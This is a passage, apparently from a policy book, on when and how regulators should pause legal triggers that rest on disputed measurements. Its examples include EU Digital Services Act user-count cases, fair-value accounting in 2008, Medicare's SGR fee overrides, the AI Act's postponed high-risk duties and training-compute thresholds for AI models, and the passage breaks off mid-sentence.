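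EU law presumes that the EU's acts are lawful. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a lawsuit does not suspend the act it challenges, but a judge may suspend it in exceptional cases. Article 279 allows other interim measures. The EU General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023) sets out the conditions. The applicant must show a prima facie case, meaning an argument serious enough to deserve a full examination, and urgency, meaning that serious and irreparable harm would probably occur before the judgment. If either is missing, the application fails. The judge may then weigh the applicant's interests against everyone else's. Financial loss counts as irreparable only if it would threaten the company's survival before the judgment or substantially change its market share.

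An applicant can meet this test with a weaker legal argument than the American one requires. Unlike the break-even rule, however, it does not let a high probability of winning make up for a lack of serious harm, so a company that is almost certain to win gets no suspension if money can repair its losses. This makes some sense, because a false alarm does less damage when somebody can compensate the company afterward.

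### Amazon's eight-month suspension

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission designates a service as very large, the company must, among other things, assess and reduce the risks the service creates, commission independent audits and pay a supervisory fee. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover and that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026.

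The Commission designated Amazon's store in April 2023. Amazon sued in July and asked the court to suspend two duties while the case was pending. One duty was to offer customers recommendations that do not rely on profiling them. Amazon feared that customers who chose this option would see irrelevant products, blame Amazon and leave for good. It added that it could never prove afterward how many customers it had lost because of the duty. That objection has some force, since a loss is hard to compensate if it can't be measured. But the court's president found the harm too uncertain, because customers would choose for themselves and Amazon was free to explain what they would lose.

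The other duty was to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on the site, including who paid for each one and how many people it reached. Amazon said some of this was confidential, and no court can make published information secret again. In September 2023 the president suspended publication but required Amazon to keep compiling the archive, so it would be ready if Amazon lost its case.

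The Commission appealed, arguing among other things that it had no chance to answer Amazon's submission on confidentiality. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, lifted the suspension in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). According to the legal site IPPT (2024), he accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious harm but gave more weight to the risk of delaying the law's aims, possibly for years. The suspension had lasted about eight months, counting a temporary order from the previous July.

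He was right about the years, since the General Court did not dismiss Amazon's main case until November 2025. A suspension lasting until that judgment would have spared the company the duty for more than two years. The same court refused similar requests from the owners of Pornhub and XVideos in 2024, following the Amazon order, as A&L Goodbody's *EU Courts again refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* (2024) reports.

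Amazon mainly challenged the law itself, not the user count. Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA* explains that the judges left the choice of the 45 million threshold to the legislature because they found it neither arbitrary nor plainly unsuitable. But a company that did dispute the count would, like Amazon, have to show irreparable harm. If a platform counted 44 million users and the Commission counted 46 million, the platform's argument might well be serious enough to deserve a full examination, but being close to the threshold would not make the duties any more damaging.

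### Who has to get the count right

Platforms report their own user numbers. Under the DSA, the Commission "may" lay down a counting method in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member governments can block. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* noted in November 2026 that the Commission had still not done so.

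The German fashion retailer Zalando argued that it was below the threshold. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part of the site counts as an online platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated from the other sellers' share of sales that only about 30 million should be counted.

The General Court rejected Zalando's argument in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the count includes everyone who sees the other sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything. For some products, shoppers saw the same page whoever was selling and learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando could not separate the people who had seen the other sellers' information from those who had not,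 so the Commission could count all 83 million.

Zalando also complained that the law was too uncertain without an official method. It told Euronews (2025) that companies were counting in different ways, which led to an "incoherent, uneven application of the law". That description is fair, but according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court held that a company must choose its own reliable method that does not undercount. This puts the burden on the party that holds the data. Zalando designs its own pages, so it was also better placed than the Commission to find a way to tell the two groups apart.

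The video site Stripchat lost a closer argument in October 2026. Its owner had removed duplicate visitors and then cut the total by 49 percent to exclude people who looked at one page and left. The Commission considered that the visitor figure already excluded such people, so it undid the second cut and arrived at about 62 million users. The cut accounts for almost the whole dispute:

$$62 \times (1 - 0.49) \approx 32 \text{ million},$$

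close to the 31 million that the owner had reported. The General Court accepted the Commission's reasoning. It added that the Commission did not have to work out a better correction if the company had not done so.

The owner later recalculated and got 37 million, still under the threshold. If that figure is right, the designation was a false alarm, but the court refused to consider it. Legal 500 explains that a designation is judged on the data available when the Commission made it, because user figures keep changing and no decision would be final if later corrections counted. New data can still support a new decision, and the Commission had already ended Stripchat's designation in 2025. A company with a better count therefore needs to produce it before the Commission decides. Stripchat's owner can still appeal until late December 2026, and Peers lists the appeals by Zalando and Amazon as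 pending.

### Annulled decisions that stay in force

TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have won a case against the Commission over how it counted users for its 2023 supervisory fee. The Commission charges the designated services this fee each year to cover the cost of supervising them, and divides the total according to how many users each service has. For 2023 it did not rely on the companies' own counts, because they had used different methods and some had claimed confidentiality. Instead, it applied one method to all of them, using data from the analytics companies Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

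In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. A common method treats companies equally, and the fee depends only on how their user numbers compare with each other. If the method overstated every company's user numbers by 20 percent, each company's share of the bill would stay the same, but the same bias could push a service over the 45-million-user threshold.

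But the judges annulled the decision because the Commission had adopted the method in the wrong form. Under the DSA, the Commission "shall" set out a detailed fee methodology in a delegated act. The Commission had instead attached the method to each company's bill, bypassing the national experts it had to consult and the Parliament and governments that could have objected. The judges rejected its argument that a detailed act might need updating every year. The difference between "may" and "shall" helps explain why the lack of an official method invalidated the fee but not Zalando's designation.

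The court then kept the annulled decision in force. EU judges can do this under Article 264 of the treaty, and they gave three main reasons:

- They had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay a fee, only with how the Commission had adopted the method for calculating it.
- Refunds to TikTok and the other companies that had sued could have left the Commission without the money to supervise them.
- The Commission could not issue a new bill until it had adopted a delegated act, so TikTok would for a time have owed a fee that nobody could charge.

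Meta's case ended the same way. The Commission told Insurance Journal (2025) that it had to make only a "purely formal correction" and that the court had confirmed its method was sound. The second claim overstates the ruling, because the court annulled the decision without ruling on TikTok's other arguments, that the method discriminated between platforms and departed from the legal definition of a user.

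American courts have a similar device, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a federal appeals court faulted how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided its annual fees among the companies it regulated. The court sent the rule back for a better explanation but left it in force, partly because otherwise the agency would have had to refund a year's fees and might never have recovered them. It weighed how serious the flaw was against how much disruption striking the rule down would cause.

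A court can therefore find a measurement unlawful and still keep its consequence in force while the agency repairs the method. This gives an agency that fears losing a case less reason to suspend the trigger in advance, and a company that wins may get no immediate relief. The approach works for fees, since a later decision can return any overpayment, but it would suit Amazon's archive badly, because a company that has published its secrets cannot make them secret again if the method changes. Keeping the consequence in force is also easier to defend when the flaw is in the procedure, because a court that found a service had fewer than 45 million users could no longer say that the duty itself was sound.

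The correction in the fee cases may also affect who has to comply. The General Court said that "user" must mean the same thing for fees and for designation, so a counting method written for one may well shape the other. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, points out that this matters most to smaller and hybrid services, because the counting method could decide whether they cross the threshold.

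The court gave the Commission at most 12 months for the repair, starting when the judgment becomes final. The Commission appealed both rulings in November 2025, so the 12 months will not start until the appeals end. Meanwhile, it has continued to charge fees. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records €54.8 million in fees for 2025, all paid on time, and eleven court cases over fees still open in March 2026. TikTok won its case over the 2023 fee in September 2025, paid the 2025 fee by the end of December, and then challenged that fee in court too.

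## Choosing the form of a pause and making sure it ends

An official who can pause a trigger usually has milder options, which may include repairing the measurement or stopping only the part of the consequence that would be hard to undo. If only a full suspension will work, its terms matter, because a badly written pause can last years longer than the reason for it.

### From a correction to a full suspension

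Suppose that a sensor in a river reads 54 micrograms of a solvent per liter, and the threshold is 50. A factory upstream must now send the regulator weekly reports, warn swimmers, pay a charge of $2,000 a day and install a $5 million filter. The owner says that the sensor reads too high. From the mildest response to the strongest, the regulator could:

1. Correct the method. An engineer tests the sensor on water with a known amount of solvent, works out the bias and adjusts the readings. The threshold and the duties stay the same.
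2. Use a substitute measure. The regulator sets the sensor aside and has a laboratory test bottles of river water.
3. Suspend only the costly duties. The factory keeps reporting and warning swimmers, but does not have to order the filter yet.
4. Apply the consequence provisionally. The factory pays the daily charge, and the regulator returns the money with interest if the true level was below 50.
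5. Suspend in full. The factory has no duties until the dispute is over.

A correction is appropriate when the bias is known, and it keeps the swimmers protected, just as the soot limit stayed in force while the EPA corrected its T640 readings. If the only problem is random error, a guard band set in advance is enough. The danger is that whoever chooses the correction may already know what result it will produce. For example, the British Treasury's decision to charge the pension remedy over four years pushed the firefighters' scheme far above the ceiling. A correction deserves more trust if its author publishes the formula and applies it to everyone, including those it hurts.

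A substitute instrument works even if nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the first one. Georgia switched to filter samplers at most of its T640 sites while the correction was still disputed. The official has to check that the threshold means the same thing on the new instrument. If the laboratory strains out sediment before it tests the water, it may find less solvent than a perfect sensor would, and a limit of 50 would then be looser than before. Choosing the substitute before anyone has seen its readings also helps, because an official with two sets of numbers can pick the convenient one.

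Splitting the duties makes sense because their costs and benefits usually differ. The official can calculate the break-even probability, C/(C + H), for each duty. Suppose warning swimmers needlessly would cost $1,000, while failing to warn them about polluted water would do a net $19,000 of harm. The factory should then warn swimmers if the probability that pollution exceeds the threshold is above 5 percent. If an unnecessary filter would waste $5 million and delaying a necessary one would do a net $5 million of harm, the break-even probability for the filter is 50 percent. At a probability of 20 percent, the factory should keep warning swimmers and wait before ordering the filter.

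Reporting should usually be the last duty to be suspended, because it takes little effort and the reports may help settle the dispute. The first judge in Amazon's case likewise suspended the company's duty to publish its advertising archive but not its duty to compile it.

Provisional application suits payments because they can be refunded. TikTok's supervisory fee works roughly this way, since the European Commission has kept the money and can return any overpayment later. If the factory fears that the regulator will spend the money, or the regulator fears that the factory will go bankrupt, the factory can pay into an account that neither side may touch until the dispute ends. Repayment is less useful when the trigger confers a benefit. A government that provisionally paid higher pensions might have to ask pensioners to return the money, which few ministers would want to do.

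A full suspension lifts every duty the trigger imposes on the regulated party, so the people the trigger protects lose all of that protection. It is reasonable when nobody can correct or replace the disputed figure, even temporary compliance would do lasting damage, and a named event will soon settle the dispute. It is also simple to run, which helps when thousands of parties would otherwise argue about which duties still apply to them. But an official who chooses it should be able to explain why each milder response would fail.

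### Repairing an accounting standard in 2008 and 2009

During the 2008 financial crisis, some American bankers and politicians wanted to suspend Statement 157, an accounting standard that tells companies how to measure "fair value". Fair value is roughly the price they could get for an asset in an orderly sale on the day of the accounts. People often call this mark-to-market accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, issued Statement 157.

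In 2008 hardly anyone was buying certain mortgage-backed securities, and some of the few sellers were desperate for cash. A bank that valued its own securities at the prices those sellers accepted had to report large losses. Losses on some kinds of holdings reduced its capital, and too little capital set off the regulatory triggers that Congress had created in 1991. Critics of the accounting standard feared that a sound bank could get into trouble because of a price that only a desperate seller would accept.

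Congress responded on October 3, 2008, in the law that also set up the bank bailout. According to the U.S. Code, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, may suspend Statement 157 for any company or category of transaction if it finds that doing so is in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors. The law also preserved the SEC's existing powers, so it confirmed a power to suspend without implying that the SEC had lacked one. It gave the SEC 90 days to study the standard, including its effects on balance sheets, investors' information and that year's bank failures.

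This was a sensible way to handle an urgent complaint. The SEC could act at once if it had to, and Congress would have evidence within three months.

SEC staff delivered their 211-page study on December 30, after analyzing data from a range of financial institutions, collecting public comments and holding three roundtables. The SEC's *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards* (2008) reports that fair value did not appear to have played a meaningful role in the 2008 bank failures. The staff attributed the failures to growing loan losses, doubts about asset quality and, in some cases, the loss of lenders' and investors' confidence. Investors generally thought fair value made accounts more transparent. The staff recommended keeping the standard and improving it, above all with guidance on how to value assets when nobody is trading them.

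If loans were going bad, suspending the standard would have hidden the losses without preventing them. That is a strong argument against suspension, but the finding about failures does not resolve every complaint, because low prices might have led a bank to cut its lending without causing it to fail. The study's conclusions were also only the staff's, and the SEC itself expressed no view on them.

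FASB then had to decide how a bank should treat a price from a market with little trading. Suppose a bank owns a bond with a face value of $100. In the only recent sale, a fund that needed cash that week sold the bond for $40. The bank expects repayments that would make it worth $70. FASB's draft guidance would have let the bank presume that the sale was distressed, because the market was inactive, unless someone proved otherwise. The accounting firm Deloitte (2009) noted that FASB dropped this presumption from the final version, so the bank instead has to weigh the evidence on whether the seller was forced to sell.

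The difference is large because a repair that always excuses the party with the bad reading has the same effect as a suspension. In a frozen market, the presumption would have let banks set aside almost any inconvenient price, which would have nearly suspended the standard where it mattered most.

FASB (2009) issued the final guidance on April 9, along with new rules on how to report lasting losses on securities and on what companies must disclose. The disclosure rules made companies report fair values more often, so outsiders got more information during the dispute. The guidance and rules applied to accounts for periods ending after June 15, 2009 (IAS Plus, *FASB issues FSPs on fair value and impairments*, 2009), though FASB let some companies start early. The guidance came six months after Congress passed its law. That is slow for a banking crisis, and the delay is the main argument against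 repair. If the study had found that the standard was causing sound banks to fail, a short suspension until April would have been easy to defend.

### What the terms should cover

An order that suspends a trigger needs six terms. The river dispute can illustrate them, this time with the regulator pausing both the daily charge and the filter.

- Scope. The pause should cover only the readings and the duties that are really in doubt. If one sensor is suspect, factories on other rivers should keep complying. EU legislators kept to a narrow scope in July 2026, when they gave companies four more months to make AI-generated content identifiable, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August.
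- Duties that continue. Measurement should always go on, because otherwise nobody will know later what the river was like during the pause. The factory should also keep its reports and its warnings to swimmers.
- Who settles the dispute. The order should name a person or a laboratory with nothing to gain from the answer. In the British pension case the Treasury decided whose cost the remedy was, while its own budget depended on the decision.
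- The evidence required. The regulator might accept the sensor if it comes within 5 percent of the laboratory's result in 19 of 20 paired samples. The order should also state what happens if the tests are inconclusive, or if the factory fails to hand over its data.
- The long-stop date. On that date the duties return whether or not anyone has settled the dispute. The break-even calculation gives an upper limit for it. In the earlier example of the AI developer's $10 million facility, a pause stopped being worthwhile after eight months.
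- The paused period. The regulator has to decide beforehand what the factory will owe for it if the sensor proves to have been right.

It is easy to forget to decide what happens to the charges that go unpaid during a pause. If the factory is charged $2,000 a day, a 90-day pause saves it $180,000. The regulator could let it keep the money, collect it in installments or demand it all on the day the pause ends. A factory that will have to pay the full sum with interest gains little from delay, so it has less reason to ask for a pause unless it expects to win the dispute. But the debt must stay small enough to collect, because if paying it would close the factory, everyone involved will look for a reason to extend the pause.

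An extension of the pause is a new decision, and the order can state this. It can also require fresh evidence and a named official's signature for an extension, or allow only one. These terms bind an agency quite well but barely constrain a legislature, which can always pass another law.

### How Medicare's fee cut grew to more than a quarter

From 2003 to 2014, the US Congress passed 17 laws to override a cut in doctors' fees.

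Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, pays doctors from a list of fees. Officials give each of about 7,500 services a relative value and multiply it by a dollar amount called the conversion factor (O'Sullivan, 2003, *Medicare*). In 2001 the factor was $38.2581, so a service with a value of 2.3 earned a doctor $87.99. The list limits the price of each service but not how many services doctors provide. In 1997 Congress therefore tied the fees to total spending with a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR).

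Under the SGR, officials compared what Medicare had spent on doctors since April 1996 with a target. The target grew with fees, the number of patients, the economy and changes in the law. Fees rose faster than doctors' costs if spending was below the target, and rose more slowly or fell if it was above. The adjustment could raise fees by at most 3 percent in a year and lower them by at most 7 percent.

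The first cut came in 2002. Doctors' costs had risen 2.6 percent, the adjustment was at its limit of minus 7 percent, and the law took off another 0.2 percent:

$$1.026 \times 0.93 \times 0.998 \approx 0.952,$$

a cut of 4.8 percent. Congress let it happen. A further cut of 4.4 percent was due in 2003.

That second cut rested partly on inaccurate forecasts. Officials had set the targets for 1998 and 1999 too low because they expected more patients to leave traditional Medicare for managed-care plans than actually did, and because their forecasts of economic growth were also wrong. The law allowed them to revise each year's figures twice, and they concluded that they could not revise them again. In February 2003 Congress added a clause to a spending law that let them use the actual figures, which turned the 4.4 percent cut into a 1.6 percent increase.

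Even this correction was expensive, because later fees would build on the higher one. Holtz-Eakin (2003), the director of the Congressional Budget Office, put the cost at $54 billion through 2013. He also thought the clause gave officials no new legal power, since it only protected their recalculation from court review.

The 2003 law was a good response to a disputed number. Someone had found a specific error, better data existed, and the trigger resumed with the right figures. But as O'Sullivan pointed out, Congress had left the formula alone, and spending was above the target even with the corrected data. The next cut was due in 2004, and this time Congress replaced it with an increase.

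The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014) sets each year's formula against what Congress enacted:

| Period | Change under the formula | Change that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% (average over the year) |
| 2004 | −4.5% | +1.5% |
| 2005 | −3.3% | +1.5% |
| 2006 | −4.4% | +0.2% |
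| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
| January to June 2008 | −10.1% | +0.5% |
| January and February 2010 | −21.3% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |
| January to March 2014 | −20.1% | +0.5% |

The jump in 2008 came from how Congress treated the paused period. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) describes two approaches. The early overrides used "clawback", in which the extra spending counted against the target and the formula would recover it through later cuts within the 7 percent limit. As the overrides piled up, a full recovery would have taken more than ten years. From 2006 Congress used the "cliff" approach. Each law required officials to calculate fees after the override ended as though it had never existed.

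The 2007 freeze shows how a cliff works. Without it, fees would have fallen 5 percent, to 0.95 of their old level. The formula then produced a new cut of about 5.4 percent for 2008. Doctors would have taken both at once:

$$0.95 \times 0.946 \approx 0.899,$$

or a fall of 10.1 percent. On paper a cliff made each override look cheap, because budget forecasters had to assume that the law would take its course and the cut would follow.

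MedPAC (2012), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, measured the accumulated gap. The formula's updates would by then have left fees at 0.753 of their starting level, while the actual updates had brought them to 1.038. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.753}{1.038} \approx 0.725,$$

so a restart would have lowered fees by 27.5 percent, and a doctor who had been getting $100 for a visit would have got $72.50.

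All 17 overrides had end dates, and the shortest lasted a month. Three times in 2010, Congress let an override expire before passing the next one, and in June it had to restore the fees retroactively. The end dates forced Congress to vote repeatedly but never ended the pause, I think for two reasons.

After 2003, the main complaint was about the formula's design. It cut every doctor's fees by the same percentage if doctors as a group provided too many services, so a doctor who ordered fewer scans took the same cut as one who ordered more. MedPAC had recommended replacing the formula as early as 2001. A few more months of data could not settle a dispute about design, so the overrides could help settle it only if Congress used the time to agree on a replacement.

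The other reason is that the restart became less credible each time. The government went through with a cut of about 5 percent in 2002, but no one expected Congress to cut fees by more than a quarter when doctors could stop taking new Medicare patients. A long-stop date puts pressure on the parties only if they think the consequence will follow.

Officials did make one repair to the formula. From 2010 they left out the cost of the drugs doctors gave patients, which doctors had long objected to counting because they had no control over the prices. Without those drugs, total spending would have first passed the target in early 2005 instead of the spring of 2002, so an earlier change might have reduced or delayed the first cuts. By 2010 the scheduled cut was already 21.3 percent.

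The overrides look bad mainly as a series, since Congress had a reasonable defense for each one. After the 2002 cut, some doctors reportedly stopped seeing new Medicare patients, and a larger cut could have made it much harder for old people to find a doctor. The threat of a cut may even have saved money, because doctors who were grateful for a freeze were in no position to ask for a raise. Actual fees had risen by only 3.8 percent in total, according to MedPAC.

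The SGR ended when repeal became cheaper and Congress had a replacement. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years dropped from $273.3 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion by February 2013, mostly because Medicare had been spending less on doctors than forecasters expected. Three congressional committees approved replacements in 2013. The last override expired at the end of March 2015, when fees were due to fall by about 21 percent (Congressional Budget Office, 2015). President Obama signed the repeal on April 16, according to Hahn and Blom's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015).

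Congress could have written better terms in 2004. It could have asked MedPAC for a new formula by a set date and promised to vote on it. It could also have set a milder default, such as cutting fees 1 percent a year until they reached the level the formula required. Doctors would have disliked these cuts, but they might have believed Congress would make them, which would have given them a reason to help design something better.

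### The AI Act's postponed high-risk duties

In July 2026, the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act less than four weeks before it was due to apply. The postponed rules cover two groups of "high-risk" AI systems, those for sensitive uses such as sorting job applications and those in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Among other things, the rules require companies that sell these systems to check the quality of their data, document how the systems work and make sure that people can oversee them.

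The EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were missing. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system robust, into tests that a company can run. The bodies that write the standards were late, and governments were late in naming the authorities and inspectors. No threshold or measurement was in dispute, since a system is high-risk because of what it is for. The delay also wasn't a suspension in the strict sense, because the duties had not begun. (The Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those above the compute threshold, were already in force, and the EU did not postpone them.) The case is still useful here because EU legislators had to choose between two ways of ending a delay.

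The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed that November, would have given companies 6 or 12 months to prepare once the Commission decided that enough support was available. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would have started on long-stop dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, removed the need for a decision and made the long-stop dates the fixed start dates.

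| Group | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the finding, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the finding, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Under the proposal, a finding on 1 March 2027 would have started the duties for sensitive uses on 1 September, three months before the long-stop date. A finding after 2 June 2027 would not have affected when those duties started, because the long-stop date would have come first.

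A pause that ends on a finding has the advantage of ending when the reason for it does. If the standards had arrived early, the Act would have protected people early. But the test was loose, because the Commission was to look for measures that help companies comply, and these might include standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. It would therefore have been judging partly its own work. Companies could also have had as little as six months' notice before the duties applied. Because companies help write standards, one that disliked the duties would also have had a reason to let the drafting drag on until the long-stop date.

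Fixed dates remove that reason, and every company can plan around them. But everyone gets the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready a year early. On balance I think the legislators chose well for the first group, where an early finding could have shortened the delay by only a few months. The case for a finding would be stronger if the long-stop date were years away.

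Neither version solves the problem of standards being late again. The duties would begin without them, companies would ask for another delay, and legislators could grant it, as Congress did with doctors' fees. The final law requires the Commission to publish guidelines for the regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before those duties start. But the recital about the new dates says only that the Commission should have standards and the other support companies need in place "in due time". A firm date for the missing standards would have done more to prevent another postponement.

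Supporters of the delay argued that without standards, companies would pay more to comply and countries would interpret the duties differently. This is a fair point, since a company that designs its own tests may have to start again when the official ones appear. The Commission estimated that its whole package, which included the delay, could save between €297 million and €433 million.

The Commission's case was less convincing on the harms of delay. It made no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options to compare meaningfully, but Parliament and the member governments then adopted a different option. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the duties themselves would stay the same. But a person rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 has lost a protection that the original law would have provided.

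Some critics objected that the delay fixed nothing. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. If the Act does demand too much, standards will not help much, because they will specify the same demands. Her complaint is about what the law should require, so a delay to wait for standards could not have answered it.

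The delay will also have effects after it ends. Under the AI Act's grace period, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Moving the start by sixteen months therefore gives companies sixteen more months to qualify. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could be sold to private employers for years without ever meeting the high-risk duties, while a rival released in January 2028 has to meet them from the first day.

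## Whether to suspend training-compute thresholds

The July 2026 delay did not cover the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The heaviest of these duties depend on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. France and Germany want to raise the threshold to spare their companies, while some researchers argue that it misses models whose abilities do not come from a huge training run.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

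In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing the threshold creates only a legal presumption that a model has them. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act.

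California's 2025 law SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model above the threshold, according to the National Law Review. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly's bill analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Penalties are modest, with a maximum of $1 million per violation according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Only the legislature can change the threshold, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to do so.

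New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it applied only if the computation cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the federal threshold. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models, and what they found when they tested the models' weaknesses by attacking them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of such rules, lists no federal successor. In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude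 drives over 25% of its research and development*. In June, the White House was still pushing for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #172*. A moratorium could stop California's trigger for reasons unrelated to measurement.

### What counts as training compute

Two developers can measure identical training runs correctly and report different totals, because training a modern model involves several kinds of computation. After pre-training, developers use fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever scored well. They may also use synthetic data, generated by an AI model, or distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger "parent" model.

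Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training. The Commission's guidelines are much broader and generally require developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out computation used for testing the finished model, for experiments that only taught its staff something, and for training a parent model.

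The choice of rule can decide whether a model crosses the threshold, as these invented figures show:

| Computation | FLOP | Pre-training only | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^24 | Does not count | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^24 | Does not count | Counts |
| Testing the finished model | 0.4 × 10^24 | Does not count | Does not count |
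| Training the parent model | 40 × 10^24 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Total | | 7.0 × 10^24 | 10.7 × 10^24 |

Heim and Koessler argued that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also thought recounting after every adjustment to a model was impractical, and noted that the known statistical link between compute and performance was for pre-training. The first argument has weakened because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores improved almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, around when this shift began. A count that leaves out a growing source of ability becomes a worse proxy each year, so the Commission's rule is better. California also counts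 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Distillation is a harder case. In the example, counting the parent model's training compute would raise the total to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. One reason to count it is that a small model distilled from a strong one may get much of its ability from the parent's training. But then even a model small enough to run on a phone could exceed the threshold. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, dealt with this by covering a distilled model separately if its own computation cost more than $5 million.

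One of the Commission's exceptions also gives developers a reason to publish their synthetic data. Developers do not have to count computation that produced publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The developer in the table could therefore publish its synthetic data and reduce its total to 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, without changing the model. Few developers would give away valuable data for this, but one just over the threshold might.

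As a rough rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes over the legal duties if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original computation. The simplest way to avoid the threshold, hiring a contractor to do some of the training, does not work because the Commission counts a contractor's work as the original developer's own.

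Disputes over how to count training compute don't justify suspending the thresholds, because the European Commission can improve its counting rules at any time. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so a developer who objects can go to court.

### The 30 percent margin

Some disputes really are about measurement. Under the guidelines, a developer can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed would perform

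$$10{,}000 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.40 \approx 1.03 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At 35 percent, the total would be 9.0 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The regulator should be able to tell which figure is right from the developer's logs, so it can request them and doesn't need to suspend the threshold.

The Commission's 30 percent margin depends on the developer's best judgment, and the developer must write down its method and assumptions. The margin applies to the estimate and does not move the threshold. A developer that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, even though the margin allows for a true figure as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

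The decision can depend on whether "30 percent" means an outer limit or a typical error, as in the earlier calculation for a model at 8 × 10^24. The Commission could add a sentence to its guidelines saying which it means. It could also ask developers to send it their figures whenever the top of the margin reaches the threshold, meaning any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. The burden on developers would be very small if such an estimate triggered only a report.

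### Getting the same ability from less compute

A more basic complaint is that 10^25 FLOP buys more ability every year, because developers keep finding better training methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to produce would take

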